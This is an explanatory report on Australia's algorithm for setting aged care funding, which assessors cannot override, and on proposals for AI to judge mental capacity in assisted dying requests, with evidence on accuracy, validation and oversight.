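A second official, the assessment delegate, signs the result. Senator David Pocock asked what purpose the delegate served if she couldn't change the result. Julia Atkinson, a department official, replied that the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. The delegate's decision consists of running the algorithm and confirming that the answers describe the person accurately.

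The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) has released internal documents that set out when assessors may override the algorithm. They may do so to recommend short-term help, such as end-of-life care, or a place in a residential home. They may not change the level of ongoing home care, for example from level 3 to level 4, so the algorithm replaces their judgement on that decision. The department planned to send assessors this guidance on 31 October 2025, the day before the new law took effect.

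A separate algorithm decides how urgently each person needs the funding, which affects how long they wait. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a complaint to the Ombudsman from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and was given a wait of ten to eleven months. SBS News reports that John Wilson died in late April, three weeks before his funding came through.

More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. When there isn't enough care for everyone, some people will die waiting even if the algorithm ranks them perfectly, so these deaths aren't evidence that it ranked people wrongly. Researchers could test the ranking by giving clinicians the files of two applicants at a time, asking which person should go first, and comparing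 their answers with the algorithm's.

The department says the tool is not AI because people wrote its rules and it doesn't learn from data. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* also describes it as rules-based. Like any scoring rule, the tool still needs testing on real people.

### What the trials tested

The department told the Ombudsman that it had run 22,000 live trials of the IAT's questions in 2023, and that more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

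Flinders University also oversaw a small trial in 2022, in which actors played the applicants. Assessors could still override the result at that stage.

The 2023 trial would have been weak evidence of accuracy even if the tool had never changed. It was mainly meant to collect data for designing the funding levels, not to check results against a reference standard. According to Hindustan Times, experts used people's answers to estimate how much support they would need. It would have been better to record what care people went on to receive and how well they did on it, but there is no public evidence that anyone has done so.

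Taylor Fry, a consultancy, reviewed the trial data for the department, mainly to judge whether they were good enough to build a system that would run alongside human funding assessments in 2024–25. It also thought it prudent to run the system for a time without letting it affect funding (a silent trial). Its review excluded the most important question, which was whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

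The IAT came into use on 1 July 2024 (Wells, *New tool to improve aged care assessments*), 16 months before its results became binding. During those months, the department could have compared the algorithm's levels with the ones assessors would have chosen, and asked independent experts to judge a sample of the disagreements. The 200,000 assessments may still contain enough information to do this.

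Taylor Fry also found that assessors had used the depression scale and the two incontinence scales for fewer than 3% of people each, or under 660. This was probably because few people met the criteria for them, but it left little data for deciding how much those problems should count. If 660 people were spread evenly over eight funding levels, each level would have about 80.

The gap in memory testing is more worrying. Assessors rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. If an assessor skips one today, the algorithm may rate an applicant with undiagnosed dementia as healthier than she is.

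Officials later acknowledged that they had not audited the final algorithm or consulted anyone on it, according to Rintoul, in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*. Aged Care Guide adds that, according to evidence at a Senate hearing, the algorithm was never trialled before launch. The department's 22,000 trials don't contradict this, because they tested the questions and not the final rules for turning answers into funding.

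### The Ombudsman and Robodebt

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on 26 October 2026. He wrote that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent", as quoted in Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. He also found that the department had not checked whether all its assessors held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. Their qualifications matter because the system depends entirely on what assessors enter.

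Anderson measured the department against the recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, a government scheme that wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients of owing money. Its main method was to spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. If a woman earned 26,000 dollars in six months, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other six, the government would treat her as having earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, even when she had earned nothing, and demand some of her benefits back.

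The royal commission recommended that agencies using automated decisions give people a way to seek review, explain the process in plain language, and publish the rules and algorithms for experts to examine. It also recommended that a body monitor and audit such decisions. Anderson found that the department had complied with neither recommendation, and said the IAT would remain a "technological black box" unless it became more transparent.

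On 6 October, shortly before Anderson's report came out, the department published information about the algorithm that sets funding levels. Anderson welcomed this but thought it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a result. Reproducing results would let them find cases in which the software misapplied its rules, but would not show whether the rules are any good.

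Davy thinks the comparison with Robodebt doesn't quite work, because Robodebt sent out debt notices with no human involved in the individual case, while the IAT begins with an interview. Errors in home care are also harder to prove. A Robodebt victim with old payslips could show that the calculation was wrong, but an applicant has no document that shows she needs level 5 rather than level 4. Robodebt does show that a system can do great harm with simple arithmetic, so the department's point that the IAT isn't AI is little reassurance.

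Anderson's investigation had good evidence that the department couldn't justify its confidence in the algorithm. But it did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, so the algorithm could be wrong for 3% of applicants or for 30%. Some press reports could leave a different impression, because they say that many of the results were inappropriate.

### Do the errors of 11 scales compound?

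Critics quoted by Hindustan Times argue that each of the 11 scales has its own error rate and that these errors compound when the tool combines the scales. If each scale were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right for about 57% of applicants (0.95¹¹).

Some of the other 43% may still get the right funding, because a mistake on one scale may be too small to change the funding level, and mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out. Assessors also seldom need all 11 scales, and with four the 57% rises to 81%.

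Suppose each scale gives 0 to 10 points, and the algorithm adds them up and divides the total of 110 into eight equal levels, each nearly 14 points wide. Applicants' totals are spread evenly across the range. Each scale has a 5% chance of being wrong, by two points up or down. The real algorithm may work differently, but this example shows what happens to errors in a sum:

| Applicants | Placed at the wrong level |
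|---|---|
| All applicants | about 6% |
| Those in the middle of a level | almost none |
| Those one point above a cut-off | about 19%, all too low |

If the algorithm adds up points, critics greatly exaggerate the danger for most people. The harm falls on people near a cut-off, who can lose thousands of dollars a year because of one mistaken answer. The department could reduce this harm by reassessing people with borderline totals, or by raising funding gradually with the score instead of in eight steps.

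Errors that all point the same way are much more dangerous, because they don't cancel out when the scores are added. If every scale in this example read one point too low, the total would be 11 points too low and 70% of all applicants would drop a level. A proud man could cause such errors by telling an assessor on the phone that he manages fine, whatever she asks about. His answers would then be wrong on many scales at once.

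If an algorithm instead sorted people through branching questions, one mistake at an early branch could send someone to a level far from the right one, even if every other answer was correct.

### What the reviews show

Applicants who disagree with a result can ask for a review. David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, a page by an opposition politician, reports 989 requests in the first five months, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. That is about 14 times as many per month. The new rules may be producing more mistakes, but people may also be complaining more because the programme is new and in the news.

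The share of reviews that changed a decision depends on how they are counted. At the Senate hearing, officials said that 24 of 181 completed reviews (13%) had led to a different decision. In a larger count by Aged Care Guide, reviewers changed 132 decisions and upheld 92, a change rate of 59%. Another 215 people had withdrawn their requests and 102 had no legal standing. Counting those as completed reviews lowers the rate to 24%.

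None of these figures is an error rate for all applicants, since only about 1% seem to have asked for a review. The reviews also may not test the algorithm, because the law requires officials to set funding levels by the prescribed method. A reviewer can presumably correct a wrong assessment answer and run the algorithm again, but can't change a badly placed cut-off.

### The government's case

The government wanted to stop similar people from receiving very different amounts of care. Greg Pugh, a senior department official, told the senators that under the old system the outcome depended on where people lived and who assessed them. Assessors approved about 20% to 25% of home-care packages at the highest of four levels, but up to 60% in some parts of the country. Older people in those places may have been sicker, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because human assessors often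 disagree.

In the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Melbourne Drive* (2026), aged care minister Sam Rae defended the algorithm as a way to apply the same rules to everyone. He said assessors still interview people and record their needs, and only the application of the rules is automatic. But assessors still differ in what they record, and they can no longer correct the result.

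The department also argues that funds are limited. If assessors could raise anyone's level out of sympathy, the money would run out sooner and people with less sympathetic assessors would wait longer. Limited funds are a good reason to control overrides, but they also make accuracy more important, because money that goes to the wrong person can't go to someone who needs it.

Pugh cited 4 billion dollars of unspent funds in the old programme as a sign that some people had received more than they needed. But some of those people may have been unable to find a carer or saving for an emergency. An MP pointed out that the government had underspent by 1.4 billion dollars in a year under the new programme, which Rae blamed on providers' lack of capacity. The two sums measure different things, but both show that unspent funds are poor evidence of how much help people need.

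In the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), Rae also recalled that some people had waited ten months just for an assessment under the old system. A better form may well have shortened those waits, but doing so didn't require a ban on overrides, since an assessor who agrees with the algorithm takes no longer than one who can't override it.

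The government could have pursued consistency by making the algorithm's funding level a default that assessors were free to change if they gave a reason. The department could have published how often assessors changed it in each region. If one region had again put 60% of people at the top level, auditors would have known to examine that region.

### Calls for an override

Anderson recommended a law that lets delegates replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only noted the recommendation. In an interim report in late November, a Senate committee called for the law to be changed immediately to let humans intervene at the point of assessment. Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, has introduced a bill to restore the override.

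The government has offered something narrower. In July 2026 it announced that assessors would be able to refer to the department any results they considered wrong, and it expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. Anderson doubted that referral would be enough. An assessor with a long waiting list may not bother to refer a case, and an applicant who does get a referral has to wait for a second official, who has never met her.

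The department also decided to let assessors edit completed assessments, which critics called a workaround in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. This will help assessors correct mistakes, but they can change only the answers, so an assessor who thinks level 3 is too low may be tempted to alter them until the algorithm produces level 4. The department would then be using those altered answers to refine its algorithm.

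An override would be more honest, but it would make decisions more accurate only if delegates used it well. The department couldn't tell the senators how often delegates had challenged a result. It could learn more by asking each assessor to record, before running the algorithm, the level she would choose. An independent panel could then judge a sample of the cases where the two differ.

The government has also announced an independent review of both algorithms and plans to publish the findings in the first half of 2027. The reviewers could estimate the error rate with a random audit. If they only read the rules and talk to interested groups, Australians will know more about how the algorithms work but not how often they are wrong.

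### The plan for disability funding

Australia also plans to use a standard assessment to set budgets in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, most of them under 65. Davy considers this a closer parallel to the IAT than Robodebt is, because both assessments turn a person's needs into scores and the weights used to set the disability budgets are not public.

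The government has chosen the I-CAN, short for Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs. An assessor interviews the disabled person and rates how often and how much she needs support in various parts of life. Unlike the home-care algorithm, the I-CAN has a published research record dating to the 2000s. In a 2009 study, Vivienne Riches and colleagues found that raters agreed well about people's everyday activities and participation. Ratings of physical and mental health were less stable over time, which they attributed to real changes in people's needs. The researchers also compared the ratings with another established scale and with the support people were receiving.

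This is useful evidence that trained assessors can measure support needs fairly consistently. But Riches and her colleagues studied an early version of the tool, and much of the research on it involved people with intellectual disabilities. The tool may work less well for someone with schizophrenia, whose needs can change from month to month, or for someone with a rare muscle disease.

The research also can't validate a budget formula that officials designed many years later. Suppose two assessors both give a man 60 points for his support needs. Their agreement doesn't show whether 60 points should entitle him to $40,000 or $70,000 a year. To test that, researchers would have to compare the formula's budgets with independent judgements of what people need, and track what happens to people whose funding falls.

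People also disagree about whether the I-CAN needs approval as a medical device. In Australia, as in Europe and the United States, the answer depends largely on what the manufacturer intends the product to do. The legal definition covers products for monitoring or compensating for a disability, which arguably includes software for measuring a disability's effects. The opposing argument is that the I-CAN helps officials plan and fund support, and doesn't diagnose or treat anyone.

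Even with an approved device, the man with 60 points could receive the wrong budget, because the regulator would have no obvious reason to check how the disability agency turns scores into dollars.

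## Could AI judge the mental capacity of people who ask for assisted dying?

No published study appears to show that AI can judge whether someone has the mental capacity to ask for assisted dying. Mental capacity is the ability to make a particular decision for oneself, and assisted dying laws generally require it. Nobody can correct a wrong approval once the person has died.

### Nitschke's proposal

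Philip Nitschke, an Australian physician who founded the campaign group Exit International, wants software to replace the psychiatrist in assessing mental capacity. He described the idea to Farrant in *The inventor of the 'suicide pod' says AI should decide*. The applicant would talk to an avatar, and the software would decide whether she had capacity. A pass would be valid for 24 hours, after which she would have to retake the test.

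Nitschke's main reason is autonomy. He thinks any adult of sound mind has the right to choose when to die, and that doctors shouldn't give or refuse permission. He also says psychiatrists bring preconceived ideas to the assessment and give conflicting answers about the same patient.

Futurism's *Inventor Building AI-Powered Suicide Chamber* reports that the inventor calls the software finished. But he told Farrant that nobody had independently validated it and that he hoped to run it alongside psychiatrists for now. The software also has no track record, because a psychiatrist assessed the only person who has died using his device.

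The argument from autonomy is not a reason to prefer software to psychiatrists. Somebody still has to choose the questions and decide which answers are good enough, so using the avatar would move the gatekeeping from doctors to a developer. Nitschke accepts that people should have capacity, so his case for software depends on whether it assesses capacity better than psychiatrists do.

### What an assessor has to establish

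Victoria, the first Australian state to pass a lasting assisted dying law, requires a person to be able to understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, use or weigh it, and communicate the decision (Peisah, Sheahan and White, *Biggest decision of them all*, 2019). Two doctors must also be satisfied that the person is acting voluntarily and without coercion.

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets a similar test in England and Wales. An assisted dying bill, which was due for its second reading in September 2026 according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill updated briefings* (2026), would adopt that test. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, the ‘support principle’ and assisted dying* (2026) points out that the bill would also adopt the Act's duty to support people in making their own decisions.

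The Act was designed for other decisions, and two of its rules fit assisted dying badly. It presumes that people have capacity until someone shows otherwise. The Complex Life & Death Decisions Research Group's *Capacity and assisted dying/assisted suicide* (2023), a submission to a parliamentary inquiry, suggests that applicants for assisted dying should perhaps have to prove their capacity instead. The Act also says that people lack capacity only if an impairment of the mind or brain causes their inability to decide. A woman who can't weigh her options because her family is pressing her to die could therefore still have capacity under the Act, so the law needs a separate test for coercion.

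Stewart, Peisah and Draper (2011), in *A test for mental capacity to request assisted suicide*, adapted the existing common-law test to requests for help to die. They wanted doctors and lawyers to be able to tell whether someone had been competent to ask. Peisah and Sheahan later revised the test and added sample questions:

| What the person must show | Sample question, shortened | What an assessor can check | What needs judgement |
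|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the illness, the alternatives and the risks | What do you expect to happen from here? | Her answer against her medical file | Whether she believes it applies to her |
| Weighs the information | Why have you chosen this? | Whether she gives reasons | Whether depression distorts them |
| Has wanted this consistently | How long have you wanted it? | Earlier statements | Whether a mental disorder changed her mind |
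| Communicates a choice | None given | Whether she repeats the choice | Whether a helper is shaping it |
| Is free of undue influence | Who first suggested it? | Whether she is alone | Whether pressure has overcome her will |

Software could mark the factual answers quite easily, but it would have far more trouble with depression, which doesn't rule out capacity but can undermine it. Malhi and Hofstede (2026) report in *Comorbid depression can compromise capacity* that about one in four cancer patients is depressed, and that depression compromises capacity in nearly a third of depressed patients. It often affects their ability to apply information to themselves. A man may correctly explain what palliative care does, and so get full marks for understanding, yet be convinced that nothing could help him because he is depressed.

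Pressure from other people is also hard to detect. Peisah and colleagues warn that screening for undue influence "will never be infallible" and say assessors should see the person alone. If the person takes an online test at home, the software may not detect someone else sitting behind the camera. At a committee hearing recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2025), a questioner said that 35% to 59% of people in four places with assisted dying had cited being a burden as a reason. Not wanting to be a burden may reflect a lifelong value, depression or repeated pressure from a relative.

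A person's state of mind can also change between assessments. Wilson Jones (2026), drawing on three decades as a psychiatrist, writes in *“Assisted dying” and the psychiatric reality of death* that hopelessness and fear after a terminal diagnosis can change dramatically even when the physical illness doesn't. Nitschke's 24-hour limit stops people from relying on an old result, but passing the test once can't show that the wish to die has lasted.

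### Do clinicians agree about capacity?

Clinicians can agree well about capacity for ordinary treatment decisions, at least when they use a structured interview. In one experiment, two interviewers separately judged whether each of 55 patients with psychiatric illnesses could consent to treatment, seeing them one to seven days apart. Both used the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, a standard set of questions, and their judgements agreed with a kappa of 0.82. *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment* (Bilanakis, Vratsista and colleagues, 2013) reports reliabilities of 0.93 to 1 for individual items in a test on 39 psychiatric inpatients. These figures are far higher than the median of 0.45 for insurance assessments of work capacity, and they count against Nitschke's claim that capacity is too nebulous for psychiatrists to agree on.

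Results from a Swiss hospital ward were less reassuring. *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment* (Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2009) covered 195 patients, 38 of whom were unconscious or had severe cognitive impairment. A senior psychiatrist judged that 14 of the other 157 lacked capacity. Experienced clinicians identified eight of those 14, and a questionnaire identified five.

The reported percentages imply that the clinicians agreed with the psychiatrist about 146 of the 157 patients, or 93%. Because so few patients lacked capacity, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.55. A program that classified all 157 patients as capable would have matched the psychiatrist's judgement 91% of the time, compared with 87% for the questionnaire, but would have missed every patient who lacked capacity.

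None of these studies measured agreement about requests to die, where assessors' own values may matter more. The Complex Life & Death Decisions Research Group expects doctors who see such a request as unusual and risky to assess capacity more rigorously than those who see it as reasonable. It also cites a study of psychiatric patients who asked for assisted death in the Netherlands. In more than half of the cases, the assessors asserted that the patient had capacity without discussing the specific criteria, so a reviewer couldn't tell from what they wrote whether they were right.

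### Tests of language models

The closest test of AI concerns guardianship, in which a court appoints someone to manage another adult's affairs. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues, 2026) turned the files of 234 people referred by Turkish courts into short written cases. The study gave three language models the cases and the relevant law, and compared their answers with the recommendations of a board made up of a psychiatrist, a neurologist and a forensic doctor.

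| Board's recommendation | Cases | Share each model got right |
|---|---|---|
| Full guardianship for mental disorder | 154 | 93% to 97% |
| No guardianship | 34 | 91% to 97% |
| Guardianship at the person's request, for age, disability or illness | 27 | 22% to 30% |
| A legal adviser only | 18 | 17% to 78% |

The remaining case concerned addiction or reckless spending. Overall accuracy ranged from 80% to 86% and kappa from 0.60 to 0.73. When the researchers repeated the test about a month later, each model gave the same answer in at least 94% of cases.

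The models did well when someone was clearly incapable or clearly independent, and poorly in between. They often recommended full guardianship for people who needed a milder measure. This was partly because the written cases didn't say whether the person had asked for a guardian, which the law requires for the milder measure.

The test also left out most of the work of an assessment. Specialists had already examined each person, and two forensic doctors had organized the findings into a standard summary. In a sample case, the psychiatrist had found "impaired insight and judgment". A model that reads this only has to work out its legal consequence, whereas an avatar would have to discover the impairment by talking to a frightened or exhausted patient. Only 2.6% of the people, about six, had major depression, so the study provides almost no evidence about the condition that matters most here.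 Another limitation is that guardianship concerns a person's ability to manage their affairs in general, while capacity for assisted dying concerns one decision.

AI has done well at rating depression from interviews. Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2023), in *The Capability of Large Language Models to Measure Psychiatric Functioning*, tested a Google medical model on 145 depression assessments and found no statistically significant difference between its scores and those of clinicians. The model and the clinicians may still have disagreed about individual patients, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out. A depression score also doesn't show whether depression is causing the wish to die, and two people with the same score may differ in their capacity to decide.

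Replacing experts with a model may not remove their inconsistency either. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared models with experts on how much support people with neurodevelopmental disorders should get, and found that the models reproduced the experts' inconsistency. The models reported more intellectual humility than the experts did, but this humility was unrelated to how consistent their decisions were. An avatar that says it is unsure may therefore be no more reliable than one that doesn't.

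### Why proof is so hard to get

Experts disagree about which judgements of capacity would be correct. The less information a person has to understand and weigh, the more likely she is to be judged to have capacity, but the Complex Life & Death Decisions Research Group found little research on what a person asking to die needs to know. Even with a fixed set of questions, someone has to choose the threshold for incapacity. *Medical Decision-Making Incapacity among Newly Diagnosed Older Patients with Hematological Malignancy* reports that 28 of 114 patients with blood cancer showed some incapacity in a structured interview. Half of the 28 were at the mildest level, so raising the threshold by one level would have halved the number of patients counted as lacking capacity.

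Researchers also disagree about values. Peisah and colleagues ask for evidence of reasoning but say the decision doesn't have to be reasonable. Malhi and Hofstede want a new test that also considers the person's welfare, because they think a depressed person's choice to die looks like a serious mistake. Such a test would protect some people whom the present one misses, but it would also let assessors refuse someone partly because they disagree with the person's choice. The Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Psychiatry and medically assisted dying* (2025) describes a related dispute over whether excluding psychiatric patients is discriminatory, or whether a mentally unwell person can truly judge the value of their own life. A panel of experts could settle individual cases only after agreeing on these questions.

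A convincing test would also need many people who lack capacity, but most applicants probably have it. Suppose 1,000 people apply and 100 of them lack capacity. The software approves 855 of the 900 capable people and five of the 100 others. It is right 95% of the time, but five of its 860 approvals are wrong, or about one in 170. To keep wrong approvals to one in 1,000 of all approvals, it would have to miss fewer than one in 100 of the people who lack capacity. By the rule of three, showing this would require it to assess about 350 such people without an error. Finding that many would take about 3,500 applicants, and an expert panel would have to assess all of them too.

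The proportion of people who lack capacity varies greatly between groups. *Weak-Supervision Expectation–Maximization Framework for Identifying Decisional Vulnerability in Older Emergency Department Patients* cites estimates from about 2.8% of healthy elderly people to 68% of patients with learning disabilities. Software that stayed within the limit among people with cancer could exceed it among people with dementia.

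After launch, the developers could hear complaints from people who had capacity but were refused by the software, but not from people it had wrongly approved, who would be dead. If the developers adjusted the software in response to complaints, it would tend to approve more people.

Applicants could also learn which answers the avatar accepts. If it had a 5% chance of wrongly passing a person who lacks capacity on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 40% chance of passing at least once. Practice could raise that further. People can also look for a lenient psychiatrist, but the psychiatrist may check with their family doctor.

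Researchers could hardly justify a randomised trial in which software alone approved some of the applicants, because the errors they wanted to count would be wrongful deaths. They could instead run a silent trial, in which the software assesses applicants but its verdict doesn't affect the decision. Nitschke's plan to run his avatar beside psychiatrists could become one if independent experts also judged each case without seeing either result. Raymont, Buchanan and colleagues used a similar panel in *The inter-rater reliability of mental capacity assessments* (2006), where experts all judged capacity to make treatment decisions from the same interview transcripts. In a silent trial, however, applicants may answer differently if they know that the avatar's verdict doesn't count.

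### What AI could do without deciding

The best argument for using AI is that human assessments are often poor, and some of their faults look fixable. Software could prompt the doctor to cover every criterion and record the answers, so that no one could approve a request by merely asserting that the patient has capacity. It could also prompt doctors to test for problems they might overlook. Peisah and colleagues note that motor neuron disease often impairs judgement in ways a clinician may not notice without a specific test.

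Recordings would let other people check the assessment. *Project DECIDE II*, a trial in dementia care, plans to record care managers' capacity assessments, if the patients agree, and have a physician or psychotherapist judge the recordings. Assisted dying services could do the same. With recordings from several dates, software could also flag when a patient who spoke of her pain in March speaks mainly of the burden on her children in May. Malhi and Hofstede recommend repeated assessments, with contributions from family, friends and doctors who know the patient.

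AI could be a second check that can delay an approval but not grant one. Suppose doctors wrongly approve ten of 100 people who lack capacity, and software that reviews the recordings flags six of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 people who have capacity. If another psychiatrist sees all 96 and judges them correctly, the wrong approvals fall from ten to four. This requires 96 extra assessments, and 90 people who have capacity must wait, which is a serious burden if they have only weeks to live. The service would need to arrange those assessments within days.

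To guard against automation bias, doctors should record their own conclusion before they see whether the software has flagged the case, and should never treat the absence of a flag as evidence of capacity.

AI might also help people understand their options before the capacity assessment. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* describes a trial in which patients who could question a language model understood the risks of a heart examination better than patients who had the usual conversation with a physician. In a simulated consultation with a later model, 71% of participants felt sufficiently informed, but only 57% felt respected. The program that explains the options shouldn't also assess capacity, because a patient could pass by repeating its phrases.

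### Why software should not replace the assessor

Doctors haven't proved that they can meet a limit of one wrong approval in 1,000 either. Malhi and Hofstede accept this, and suggest that until someone can assess capacity properly, society should perhaps reconsider whether it wants assisted dying at all. A supporter of Nitschke could reply that capable people are suffering now, and that a wrong refusal is also irreversible for someone who dies in pain before getting a second opinion.

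That is a good argument for better and faster human assessment, but a weak one for letting untested software decide. If the avatar failed to recognise depression in people who speak calmly and give coherent reasons, it would approve all of them. Two doctors might share that weakness, but at least one of them could notice that a patient has stopped taking her sister's calls, ask her son to leave the room, and come back another day to check whether she still wants to die.
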